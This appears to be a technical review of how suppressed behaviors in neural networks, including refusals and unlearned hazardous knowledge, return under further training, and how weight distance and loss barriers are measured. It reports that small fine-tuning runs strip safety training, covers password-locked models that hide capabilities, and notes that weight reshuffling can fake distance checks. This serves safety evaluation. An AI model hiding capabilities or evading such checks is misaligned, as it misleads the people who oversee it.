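# Loss landscape geometry and the recovery of suppressed behaviors in neural networks

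## Loss landscapes and what it means to suppress a behavior

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Its loss landscape is the function that assigns every possible setting of those weights a score, the loss, for how badly the network does some task. Training searches this landscape for places where the loss is low. Researchers first studied the landscape's shape to understand why training works and why some networks handle new data better than others. More recently they have used it to study a problem in AI safety, the return of suppressed behaviors. Developers routinely train a finished model to stop doing something, such as giving instructions for a weapon or reciting copyrighted text. The model stops, but a little further training, sometimes on harmless and unrelated data, brings the behavior back. This suggests that whatever produced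 the behavior was still in the weights.

Judging whether a behavior has been removed or only hidden takes at least two models. The *original model* is the model just before the training that suppressed the behavior, and the *suppressed model* is the same model afterwards. A *reference model*, which never saw the unwanted material, shows what a model without the behavior looks like, if someone can afford to train one. Developers keep versions for such comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, and outside evaluators who test the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A helpful-only version counts as the original model only if the suppressed model was trained from it. If the two models split at an earlier point in training, they also differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

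### Weights, losses and basins

A model with eight billion weights is a point in a space of eight billion dimensions. Researchers can't draw that whole space, so they draw slices of it. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) start at a model's weights $\theta$, pick a direction $\delta$, and plot the model's score at $\theta + \alpha\delta$ as $\alpha$ grows.

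For a language model the loss is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of one) that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2.9 to about 5.5 percent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. At a minimum the gradient is zero and no small move lowers the loss. Training rarely reaches a minimum exactly, so *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) counts any model as a "minimizer" if its loss on a dataset is below a small threshold. A *basin* is a connected region of weight space in which a stated loss or behavior score stays good.

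Curvature describes how fast the ground steepens around a point. For a small move $\delta$,

$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum the middle term vanishes, and a step of length $s$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$. With $\lambda = 100$, a step of 0.1 costs 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same step costs 0.00005. (Sharpness is the general name for how fast the loss rises, and its formal measures differ mainly in which directions they count.)

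A single minimum can have both flat and sharp directions, and in language models it usually does. Chen and colleagues found that almost any random direction is flat for some distance, but that the model degrades abruptly along the worst direction, which they found by optimization. *AsFT* (2025), a paper on protecting safety during fine-tuning, reports a similar asymmetry for safe behavior. The weights can move a long way along the line from the unaligned to the aligned model before safety fails, but only a little along a harmful direction. Describing a model as sitting in a wide basin is therefore incomplete without specifying the direction.

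### One point, many losses

Describing a model as "near a minimum" is incomplete without specifying which loss. The weights are one point, but each dataset and way of scoring gives a separate landscape. A chat model has one loss on ordinary web text, another on refusals of harmful requests, another on harmful answers to those requests, and another on any material someone has tried to make it forget. Some of these losses must conflict. If a model gives a refusal 99 percent probability after some prompt, all other replies share the remaining 1 percent, so low loss on the refusal forces high loss on the harmful answer. The same weights may therefore be near a minimum of the refusal loss but not of the harmful-answer loss.

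A loss can have its minimum at the suppressed model by construction. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which studies how harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals, scores a model by how far its output probabilities on harmful prompts have drifted from those of the safety-trained model. The safety-trained model therefore scores zero, the lowest possible score. It would score zero even if its safety training had been poor, so we can't infer how safe it is from its position at the minimum. But the curvature around the minimum shows the directions in which a small weight change alters the refusals most. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter output probabilities, describes this curvature.

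The apparent shape of the landscape also depends on whether the score is graded or pass/fail. Chen and colleagues saw flat-floored basins with steep walls mainly when they scored finished answers as right or wrong, safe or unsafe. With scores based on likelihood, the landscape was smooth. A refusal rate can therefore hold steady while the probability the model assigns to each refusal shrinks, and an evaluator who watches only the rate will miss this decline until the model reaches the edge of the basin and the rate drops.

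Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, give an example of models that share a basin on some scores but not on others. They connected pairs of language models that had supposedly forgotten a set of news articles. Along a path between two such models, forgetting and general knowledge stayed nearly constant, but a privacy-leakage score, for which zero is ideal, swung between −100 and +100.

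### What safety training and unlearning change

Safety training teaches a model to refuse or avoid harmful behavior, usually in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example responses, which include both answers to ordinary instructions and refusals of harmful prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when refusals make up about 5 percent of the data, the model often responds safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and is trained to favor those with higher reward scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the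 reward is $h \cdot s$. A severe violation gets zero reward even if it is useful, and a bare refusal gets little. Earlier OpenAI models such as o3 learned a simpler rule, which was to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent of the request.

The reward depends only on the prompt and the final response, so a model that can write the harmful answer but declines gets the same reward as a model that never could, provided they give the same response. The objective therefore doesn't favor removing the capability. The newer method even relies on the model keeping the knowledge, since a good safe completion on virology, for example, has to give accurate general information while leaving out the operational detail.

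Unlearning aims at more. Its purpose is to remove the influence of particular data, the *forget set*, while preserving performance on the rest, the *retain set*. A common recipe, GradDiff, minimizes the retain loss minus the forget loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - L_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

Plain gradient ascent uses only the second term. Negative preference optimization treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and discourages them while keeping the model close to a fixed earlier version. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes both methods. Because the forget loss has no upper bound, the GradDiff and gradient ascent objectives have no lower bound. A model trained with either one therefore ends up partway up a slope on the forget landscape, wherever the developer stopped training, rather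 than at a minimum.

Unlearning has a clear standard of success, which is to match a model retrained without the forget set. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, states this standard in terms of probability, because training is partly random and two retrained models never match exactly. An unlearning procedure succeeds if it is about as likely as retraining to produce weights in any given region, where the two probabilities may differ by at most a factor $e^{\epsilon}$ and a small extra term $\zeta$. When both $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ are zero, the unlearning is exact. Most practical methods are approximate and come with no such guarantee. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, sorts outcomes into behavioral suppression, where the outputs stop but the knowledge may persist; attenuation, where the internal representations weaken; and true forgetting,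 where the model is equivalent to the retrained one. It classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioral suppression.

This standard is hard to apply to a large language model. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues point out in *From Dormant to Deleted* that nobody can cleanly separate the biology a model should keep from the biology that helps to make a weapon, or find every training document that taught the latter. They therefore used small image classifiers and forget sets of particular images, for which retraining takes little compute and the right answer is known. Much of the cleanest evidence about suppression comes from models of this kind. Refusal training has no equally natural reference model.

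### Interpolation and the loss barrier

Because the original and the suppressed model have the same architecture, one can mix them weight by weight:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

This is linear interpolation, and each value of $\alpha$ gives a complete model that one can run and score. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss on this path rises above a straight line between the two endpoint losses. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 on ordinary text, the suppressed model 2.2, and the half-and-half mixture 2.9. The line is at 2.1 halfway along, so the mixture is 0.8 above it. If no other point on the path is further above the line, the barrier is 0.8. When the barrier is about zero, the two models have *linear mode connectivity*, and researchers commonly treat them as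 lying in the same basin for that loss.

This definition comes from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021). An older definition subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint losses from the highest loss on the path, which also gives 0.8 in the example. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older definition for endpoints with about equal losses. Cheng and Amiri count only the rise above the worse endpoint in some of their measurements, which would give 0.7 here.

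The difference between the definitions matters on a forget set, where suppression is meant to create a large loss gap between the endpoints. Suppose the forget loss climbs steadily from 0.5 in the original model to 4.5 in the suppressed one, with no hump along the way. The older definition gives a barrier of 2.0 (the maximum, 4.5, minus the endpoint average, 2.5), while Entezari and colleagues' definition gives zero. Two unlearned models should both have high forget loss, so the failure to look for between them is a dip rather than a hump.

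To save effort, many studies test only the midpoint between two models. Entezari and colleagues found this harmless for pairs of independently trained image classifiers, where the midpoint value came within 0.0001 of the true maximum. It is riskier between an original model and a suppressed one. Cheng and Amiri found that a mixture of the two can behave much like the original for much of the way and then forget within a short stretch. A single measurement at the midpoint could easily miss this change.

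### Two hypotheses

There are two competing accounts of suppression. In the first, training changes the model only slightly and leaves the capability in place, perhaps by lowering the probability of certain outputs without changing the mechanisms that produce them. In the second, training moves the model to a distant basin in the loss landscape where the capability no longer exists.

The small-change account has considerable support. Lubana and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves an image classifier linearly connected to the original model and relying on the same mechanisms. A classifier that learned to recognize objects by their backgrounds may still do so after fine-tuning on cleaner pictures. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that supposedly erased knowledge was still present in networks small enough for researchers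 to read the encoding of a fact in the weights. Retraining tended to restore the original encoding instead of building a new one. It is not yet known whether the same holds in large language models. Siddiqui and colleagues turned the idea into a testable conjecture that unlearned models relearn easily when they have not moved "far enough" from the original.

The table lists the results to expect under each account. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some piece of information from a model's frozen hidden activations.

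| Test | Small change, capability kept | Distant basin, capability gone |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning speed | Much faster than the reference model | About as slow as the reference model |
| Weight distance from the original | Small | Large |
| Loss barrier to the original | Low or none | High |
| Linear probes | Read the content nearly as well as in the original | No better than in the reference model |
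| Sharpness | Some small weight change undoes the suppression | No small weight change does |

The evidence is less clear-cut than the columns suggest. The right-hand column combines the claim that the model moved far with the claim that it lost the capability, but a model can move far and keep the capability. Entezari and colleagues found high loss barriers between deep image classifiers that had learned the same task from identical data, starting from different random weights. An even clearer example is renumbering a network's hidden units and adjusting the neighboring layers to match, which can move the weights a long way but leaves the outputs exactly the same.

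The geometric tests can also give conflicting results. Siddiqui and colleagues tried a method that raises the loss halfway between the original and the unlearned classifier. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods did, but the weight distance stayed fairly small, and the model resisted relearning less well than models whose weights the researchers had pushed directly away from the original. Distance predicted resistance to relearning better than barrier size did. One plausible reason is that further training doesn't have to follow the straight line between the two models, so it may go around the barrier. Lubana and colleagues easily found curved low-loss paths between image classifiers that had a barrier on the straight line between them.

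When the rows of the table disagree, relearning speed deserves the most weight because it is the only row that measures the return of the behavior itself.

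## Testing how easily a suppressed behavior returns

A relearning test measures how quickly a behavior returns when a model that has stopped showing it is trained a little further. Researchers use weight distance, loss barriers, probes and sharpness to try to predict the result without running the test. The test is simple to run, but its results are easy to misread because a network that never had the behavior can learn it too.

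### The procedure

An evaluator first chooses a behavior and a way to score it. For unlearned knowledge, the score is usually accuracy on questions about the removed material. For refusal training, it is a rating of how fully the model complies with harmful requests. Most evaluations of hazardous knowledge use multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that such evaluations often overstate how well unlearning worked, because they don't test what a model writes in its own words.

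The evaluator then gives the original, suppressed and reference models the same further training, with the same data and the same number of steps, and scores each one at regular intervals. Plotting score against steps gives a recovery curve for each model. One number, the savings, summarizes the gap between the suppressed model and the reference model:

$$\text{savings} = 1-\frac{N_{\text{suppressed}}}{N_{\text{reference}}}$$

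Here $N$ is the number of steps a model needs to reach a chosen score. If the suppressed model needs 60 steps and the reference model needs 600, the savings are 90 percent. If both need 600, the savings are zero and the test shows no trace of the behavior. The idea comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 that people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it. The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format can raise its score, and that higher score is the proper upper limit for the suppressed model.

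Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, ran a complete version of this comparison on speech recognition models with 109 million weights. To imitate how children adopted abroad lose their first language, they trained models in one set of runs on German and then switched abruptly to French. After 4,000 training updates on French, the models' accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript had dropped to 25.9 percent. They scored 25.4 percent when given scrambled audio, so they were getting almost nothing from the German speech.

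Plantinga and colleagues then trained these models on German again, alongside two kinds of reference model. One kind had been trained only on French, and the other on English and then French, which gave it a change of language without any exposure to German. The models with early German training reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only models (95 percent confidence interval 12.3 to 16.2) and 12.8 percent fewer than the English-then-French models (10.9 to 14.8). These figures imply that early training on a language other than German saved only about 2 percent, so most of the advantage came from German itself. The researchers also swapped groups of layers between models, and the advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which handle low-level features of sound.

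Savings of 14 percent are real but small, and much lower than one would expect if the model's German were intact and only superficially suppressed. The model lost its German as its weights adapted to French, without any deliberate suppression, and it retained a foundation useful for learning German rather than the language itself. Without the reference models, the recovery curve would have looked like ordinary language learning.

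### Recovery without a reference model

The opposite mistake, seeing a hidden behavior where there is none, is probably more common. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class of pictures. Their test generates random inputs to the classifier's last layer, labels the ones the classifier is least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrains only that layer, without using any real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test raised accuracy on the forgotten class from zero to an average of 32 percent for an unlearning method called Finetune. Accuracy also rose from zero to 33 percent in classifiers retrained from scratch without the class, so the gain for Finetune doesn't show that the class had survived unlearning.

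A classifier that has never seen a cat may still have features that set cats apart from dogs and trucks, and a small adjustment to the last layer can put them to use. For two other methods, Bad Teacher and DELETE, accuracy returned to 96 and 95 percent, far above what the retrained models reached. Dehghani and colleagues therefore score each method by its excess over the retrained model. They first combine the gain in forget-class accuracy, $R_f$, with a term $R_r$ that starts at 1 and falls by any loss of accuracy on the other classes:

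$$RS=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f},\qquad \Delta RS = RS_{\text{unlearned}}-RS_{\text{retrained}}.$$

A high $RS$ with $\Delta RS$ near zero means the class is easy to learn from those features, and is not evidence that unlearning failed.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that evaluators of large language models rely on benchmarks and proxy scores when they have no retrained model to compare against. Three benchmarks appear repeatedly.

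TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. Since the authors don't exist, no model already knows about them, and a short fine-tuning run on only the authors to be kept produces a reference model that never learned the rest. MUSE works similarly with other text, including news articles, and both benchmarks mostly address privacy concerns. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote them to stand in for dangerous knowledge while leaving out the most dangerous parts. Models pick up this knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text. WMDP is therefore closer to the problem developers face, but it has no reference model that can be trained quickly.

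Another reason Fan and colleagues prefer WMDP is that TOFU and MUSE require fine-tuning before unlearning. This fine-tuning makes a model noticeably worse at following instructions, which makes it harder to measure the collateral damage from unlearning.

Training a model on some of TOFU's invented facts can improve its accuracy on others it has never seen. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions it had not trained on. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these facts to recover and must have picked up patterns in the questions that help with guessing. Without this control, a researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have reported that the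 model had failed to forget.

Searching for prompts that bring out forgotten knowledge raises the same difficulty. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier attack that optimized a 100-token prefix and brought a model to nearly 55 percent on WMDP's biology questions. There are about 1,300 questions with four options each, so specifying that many right answers takes about $1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430$ bits. A 100-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so the prefix could in principle have contained the answers. That is only a bound on what the prefix could hold, and a prefix found from a handful of questions is unlikely to encode the answers to all the rest. But Feng and colleagues also showed that a prefix optimized on a model trained on the test questions raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, so some transfer of answers through the prefix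 does happen.

### What the training data can and cannot teach

How much a control matters depends on the data used for the further training.

| Further training on | If the behavior returns | If it does not return |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | Ambiguous, since the data teach it; only the speed relative to a reference model is informative | Suspect the settings or a damaged model, since even an ignorant model should learn |
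| Independent facts of the same kind | The model had kept the facts it was not retrained on | Some evidence of removal |
| Unrelated data | The model had kept the behavior | Little evidence either way |

Unrelated data give the most striking positive results. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model unlearned with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward a random vector. The model scored 29.9 percent on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25. After training on five examples from the retain set it scored 62.4 percent, against 64.4 percent for the original model. Five examples from outside the forget set can't plausibly teach the answers to more than a thousand biology questions. (Siddiqui and colleagues found that retain data alone can also revive forgotten examples in image classifiers; the weight-distance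 results bear on why.)

How well a method keeps a behavior suppressed can depend on the data used for further training. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, methods that push the model's output probabilities away from the original, such as negative preference optimization, held up better when the further training used part of the forget set. Methods that scramble internal representations, such as RMU, held up better against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A developer can therefore make either family look good by choosing which of the two tests to report.

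### Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that makes reteaching impossible or nearly impossible. They define removal strictly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if the mutual information between the two is zero, $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$. This means that if the organization had instead been founded in 1949, the unlearned weights would be the same, apart from random variation in training.

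Researchers can't compute this quantity for a real model, so they estimate it. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, make the model unlearn all of them, and then split them into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$. Retraining on $T$ can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the answers in $V$. If accuracy on $V$ comes back, those answers were still in the weights after unlearning.

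Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. Three of the datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from a standard exam-style benchmark (MMLU), and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. The unlearning used plain text and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, so a method that had suppressed only one format would not pass. Deeb and Roger tried GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, in each case keeping the loss of accuracy on other material to 5 percent or less. They report a recovery rate:

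$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Harsher unlearning did little to prevent recovery. The event years were still recoverable after RMU strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25 percent.

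A model with none of the relevant knowledge still has a recovery rate above zero because it can guess. If the original model scores 70 percent on four-option questions, random guessing scores 25 percent, which is a recovery rate of 36 percent. In that case, a model with an 88 percent recovery rate has covered about 80 percent of the distance from guessing to the original score, which is still a great deal of retained information.

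The fourth dataset used invented people with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. This allowed a control that the other datasets lacked. A model that had never been taught the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent on $V$ after retraining on $T$, so the facts were close to independent. Recovery was again high for RMU, but under 35 percent for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100 percent, a model that had never learned the facts would show roughly the same recovery as these two methods. They only hid pretrained facts, but they may have removed fine-tuned ones. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a good reason to distrust robustness claims that rest only on TOFU or MUSE, where the facts to be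 forgotten also come from fine-tuning.

They also checked that the test can detect facts known to remain in a model. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 percent accuracy. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82 percent. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83 percent.

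The test could still miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different place in the model, because uncovering some would not help uncover the others. It also requires independent facts, so it doesn't work for skills. For example, learning to write half of all computer programs will help a model write the other half.

### Capabilities known to be hidden

Another test is to hide a skill deliberately and see what it takes to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion weights to do their best work only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Strong performance with the password proves that the capability is present. The researchers then tried to bring it out by fine-tuning the models without the password. Although these models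 had not gone through refusal training or unlearning, they are a clear example of a capability that is intact but hidden.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one area usually restored performance in others too, even when each area had its own password.

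The failures are more useful to an evaluator deciding what a negative result means. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model left performance well short of the true level, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, only a reward for correct answers, recovered most of the coding ability. It did poorly on math when the locked model started out imitating a model that hardly ever solved a problem, because there were almost no successes to reward. Training on subjects that had never been locked was not very effective at unlocking the ones that had. A fully intact capability can therefore stay hidden through a good deal of unrelated training. Why unrelated data easily revive some behaviors but not others needs a separate explanation.

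Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether their models were easy to unlock because the lock was added late, by fine-tuning. In a toy task with 18-million-weight networks, models locked from the start of training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as much data as models locked afterwards. An amount of data that reliably unlocks a behavior suppressed by fine-tuning could therefore fail to unlock one suppressed during pretraining.

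### Models that never learned the material

The other extreme is a model that lacks the knowledge because its training data left it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The strict version of their filter removed between 8 and 9 percent of documents, and they saw no loss of general ability. They also took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a safety method that scrambles a model's activations when the targeted subject comes up.

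The unfiltered model serves as the relearning procedure's original model, the circuit-broken model as its suppressed model, and the filtered model as its reference model. Before any further training, the suppressed and filtered models performed about equally well on WMDP's biology questions, so an evaluator could not have told from these scores alone which model lacked the knowledge. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge answers without seeing the list of options.

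O'Brien and colleagues trained the circuit-broken and filtered models further on WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles, as a harmless case. The circuit-broken models rapidly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The researchers then trained the models on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Because these documents teach the subject, resistance here means slow learning, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of filtering will stop a determined person with enough good data. They point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, and suggest that the real obstacle is collecting the documents. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

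The WikiText result is the best evidence so far in realistic language models that relearning distinguishes suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. It covers only one subject and one model size, and the models had no instruction training. The filtered models also answered well when the relevant passage was in the prompt, so they lacked the facts but not the ability to use them.

Filtering probably couldn't produce a similar reference model for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and these were not consistently harder to make harmful by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but fails for general tendencies, such as willingness to comply, which don't require specific knowledge.

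### Tampering benchmarks for refusals

Most research on refusals instead applies many kinds of further training and reports the worst outcome. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 models with public weights, most of them with 8 billion weights or fewer. It used nine tests, including harmless fine-tuning, training on harmful examples, and direct changes to the model's activations. For each combination of model and test, it tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model, provided that model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are.

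All 21 models ended above 0.74 in their worst case. In preliminary runs, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, reached 0.86 and 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples. Sixty-four examples are unlikely to have taught models of that size to write detailed answers across many harmful subjects, so most of the ability must have been there already.

TamperBench has no reference model in the strict sense, but it includes base models, which haven't been through post-training, the stage that contains safety training. Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights, average harmfulness after malicious training was between 0.82 and 0.85, with or without post-training. By this measure, safety training left almost no lasting resistance. The comparison is rough because post-training also improves answer quality. Hossain and colleagues found signs that this improvement explains why some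 post-trained Llama models ended up slightly more harmful than their base versions.

### Budgets, learning rates and collapsed models

A suppressed model can pass a relearning test regardless of what it retains, most simply because the evaluator stopped too early. Hossain and colleagues tested defended models against a deliberately weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and harmful examples making up 2 percent of the data. On Qwen3-8B, their tuned version of a defense called Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every configuration of the two defenses they tuned. Their paper also cites a review which found that designers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result from outside testers was resistance to several hundred steps.

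A poor learning rate can make a suppressed behavior look harder to recover than it is. If the rate is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, training damages the model before it relearns anything. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the unprotected original. Feng and colleagues found that relearning also tends to take fewer examples when the new data have the same format as the data used for unlearning, for instance when both are multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who doesn't know how the developer suppressed the behavior therefore has to try several formats. The reference model should get the same search, otherwise the difference between the two models will partly reflect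 how hard the evaluator worked on each.

Collapsed models are the most deceptive case, because they can earn excellent safety scores. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, scored eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of training aimed at restoring hazardous biology knowledge. Safety at step $t$ is the error rate on WMDP biology questions, capability is average accuracy on three general tests, and the overall score adds up their product along the whole run:

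$$TRI=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

The published scores appear to be averages over the run, so they lie between 0 and 1. One of the models was a Llama 3 8B trained with TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training. Its average safety was 0.917. Safety here is the error rate on four-option questions, so random guessing would score about 0.75. A score well above that suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its average capability was 0.144, and it ranked last of the eleven models. Hossain and colleagues saw the same damage before any tampering. The TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model, and only 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.

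An attack can also look more successful than it was if it badly damages the model's general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability the model could lose, the attack settings that maximized harmfulness on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 percent. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but could probably do little to help with them.

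Multiplying safety by capability gives a low score to a model that has lost its general abilities, but it doesn't show whether a capable model has lost the suppressed behavior. The highest score in TamperTest, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no specific defense against tampering. The best defended Llama model scored 0.321, and an undefended model from a slightly later Llama release scored 0.316. With 100 questions per test, the standard error on a single accuracy is up to 5 percentage points, so gaps this small mean little. Tracking the score throughout training is still useful, because a model that resists tampering for 400 steps can end with the same score as one that fails at step 50.

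## Measuring how far the weights moved

Computing the distance between two saved models' weights takes minutes and no training, whereas a thorough relearning test takes many training runs. If a suppressed model's weights have barely moved from the original's, whatever produced the behavior is probably still in them. Experiments mostly support this inference, but they give much weaker support to the inference that a model far from the original has lost the behavior.

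### Computing the distance

The weight distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the difference between the two sets of weights:

$$d=\lVert\theta_{\text{suppressed}}-\theta_{\text{original}}\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\theta_{\text{suppressed},i}-\theta_{\text{original},i}\right)^2}.$$

If a model has three weights and they change by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3. The same calculation over one layer's weights gives that layer's distance. The squares of the layer distances add up to the square of the total distance, so an evaluator can see each layer's share of the movement.

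Raw distances are hard to compare between models of different sizes. If $n$ weights each change by about $s$, the distance is about $s\sqrt{n}$. A distance of 10 therefore means a typical change of 0.003 per weight in an image classifier with 11 million weights, but only 0.0001 in a language model with 8 billion. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the original weights. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, does this for each of the $K$ weight matrices in a transformer block, one of the stacked units that make up a language model, and then averages:

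$$r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert W_k^{\text{after}}-W_k^{\text{before}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_k^{\text{before}}\rVert_F}.$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the same square root of summed squares, applied to a matrix. A value of 0.05 means that the matrices changed by 5 percent of their own length on average. (This average counts a small matrix as heavily as a large one, so it can differ from the relative distance of the block as a whole.)

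Renumbering a network's units moves the weights without changing the outputs. When Wang reordered the attention heads in one block of Llama 3.1 8B, the block's relative distance from the corresponding block of a sibling model rose from 0.02 to 0.65. Rescaling some channels and compensating in the next layer also leaves the outputs unchanged, and it multiplied the distance by 7 to 23 in the three models tested. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle a network this way, but someone who wanted a suppressed model to look far from the original could do it in seconds. A large distance is therefore informative only if the evaluator knows how the weights were changed.

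### What counts as far

Ordinary fine-tuning is the easiest baseline to find for judging how far weights have moved. Wang compared eight base language models with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. The average relative distance ranged from 0.006 for Mistral 7B to 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B, and six of the eight pairs were below 0.05. Long further training on code or mathematics moved models from the Qwen2.5 family much further, by about 0.3 to 0.8. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on compressing stored models, reports the same pattern in individual weights. Three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B differed from their base by small amounts centered on zero, while the differences between that base and a separately trained Mistral model were far larger. Wang's instruction-following models had gone through all of post-training, so their distances don't isolate the effect of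 safety training.

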